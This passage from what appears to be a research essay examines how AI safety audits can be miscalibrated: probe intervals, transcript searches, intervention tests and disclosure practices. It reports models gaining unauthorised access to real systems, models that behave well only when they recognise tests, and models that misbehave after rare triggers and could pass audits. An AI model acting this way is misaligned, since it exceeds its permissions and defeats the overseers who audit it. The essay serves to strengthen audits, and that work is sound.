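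Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another miss in practice. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the search was sensitive, because a search that catches 80% of incidents would find all four 41% of the time.

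A simple calculation shows when extra evidence helps. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and have a strength exactly at the limit, while safe models have a strength of zero. The auditor clears any model with an estimate below 0.5. If the estimates really had a standard deviation of 0.25, this rule would clear 2.3% of dangerous models and 98% of safe ones. With the correct standard deviation of 0.57, it clears 19% and 81%. Behavioural tests and a transcript search each clear 30% of dangerous models and all safe ones. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed:

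| Evidence | Tests and search make independent errors | Tests and search miss the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and search only | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| With the probe, using its stated accuracy | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| With the probe, using its correct accuracy | 0.23% | 0.78% |

If the auditor can accept a risk of 1%, independent tests and a search are just enough without the probe, so the miscalibrated interval does no harm. If the limit is 0.1%, the auditor who relies on the stated accuracy clears the model in both columns, although the correct risk is too high in both. The miscalibrated probe still reduces the risk by a factor of about four, but the auditor believes the factor is more than 40.

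The second column may be more realistic for a model that recognises tests, because such a model could behave well in every behavioural evaluation. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Probes are attractive here because they don't rely on the model's behaviour. But an auditor who uses a probe because the behavioural tests are suspect can't count on those tests to correct the probe's mistakes.

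Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that there is unknown misalignment. It judges that each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". This stronger conclusion depends on errors in the four reasons being at least partly independent. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of current ones could share blind spots if both relied on similar tests.

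Several of METR's judgements also rely on models having limited capability. METR gave this as its main reason for agreeing with Anthropic in October 2026, and as part of its reason in the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). As models improve, this support will weaken for all such arguments at the same time, and safety audits will have to rely more on evidence about what models represent or intend.

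Intervening on the network, for example by suppressing a direction in its activations, is a better way to deal with miscalibrated intervals. The auditor can measure the effect on many inputs and compute the standard error directly, without a variational approximation. If the effects vary between inputs about as much as Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, the average over 100 independent inputs would have a standard error of only about 5% of the mean.

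But the result applies only to the intervention and prompts that the auditor tried. Joshi and colleagues point out that such an experiment can show that changing the activations at one place changes how often a model refuses under the tested conditions, but not that this is the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks. If suppressing a direction changes nothing on 300 prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change behaviour on less than 1% of similar prompts. A model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger could easily pass. Interventions therefore protect an audit better against a false claim that a direction matters than against a false claim that a model is safe.

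### What an audit report should disclose

Outside reviewers can check an interval only if the report explains how the auditor produced it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 to be generally clear, but a clearly presented interval can still be badly calibrated. An audit that relies on one should disclose:

- The exact quantity and the claim it supports. Joshi and colleagues call this quantity the estimand. A probe weight, for example, cannot support a claim about what drives the model's behaviour.
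- The prior, the variational family and the rule for stopping the optimiser, along with the software needed to repeat the fit.
- The results of a calibration test on the same activations, especially for true values near the decision limit. The auditor should report coverage separately for familiar and unusual inputs and give the number of simulations. For a small probe, a comparison with MCMC should accompany it.
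- Every feature, layer, concept and data set that the auditor examined before choosing the reported result, including those that showed nothing, and whether the final interval comes from fresh data.
- The sources of variation that the interval leaves out, such as new training seeds, other labelled prompts or a different intervention. Méloux and colleagues recommend routine reporting of stability measures because researchers often publish circuits without them.
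- The decision limit, when the auditor chose it, and the estimated rates of missed dangers and false alarms at that limit.

The report should also state how wrong the interval would have to be to change the decision. In the clearance example, an auditor who accepts a risk of up to 5% would clear the model if the standard deviation is 0.25, but not if it is above 0.30. A posterior correlation of 0.57 is enough to cause an error this large. The 0.30 limit is more useful to a reader than the 2.3% risk estimate because it shows how little room there is for error. The auditor should then repeat the decision without the interval to show whether the rest of the evidence supports it.

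Auditors should also report how much their results depend on analysis choices. METR (2026) started to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on a suite of software tasks and reported that the result depended heavily on one analysis choice. For a variational probe, an auditor could give the interval under two or three reasonable priors. If the model passes under some priors but not others, the auditor should state this in the report's summary, next to the headline figure.

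Some evidence will remain confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

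The same approach could work for intervals. A developer may have good reasons to withhold activations, prompts or the meaning of a dangerous feature. But it would be hard to justify redacting the number of features an auditor searched or the coverage of the intervals in simulations, because these reveal very little about how to build a model.
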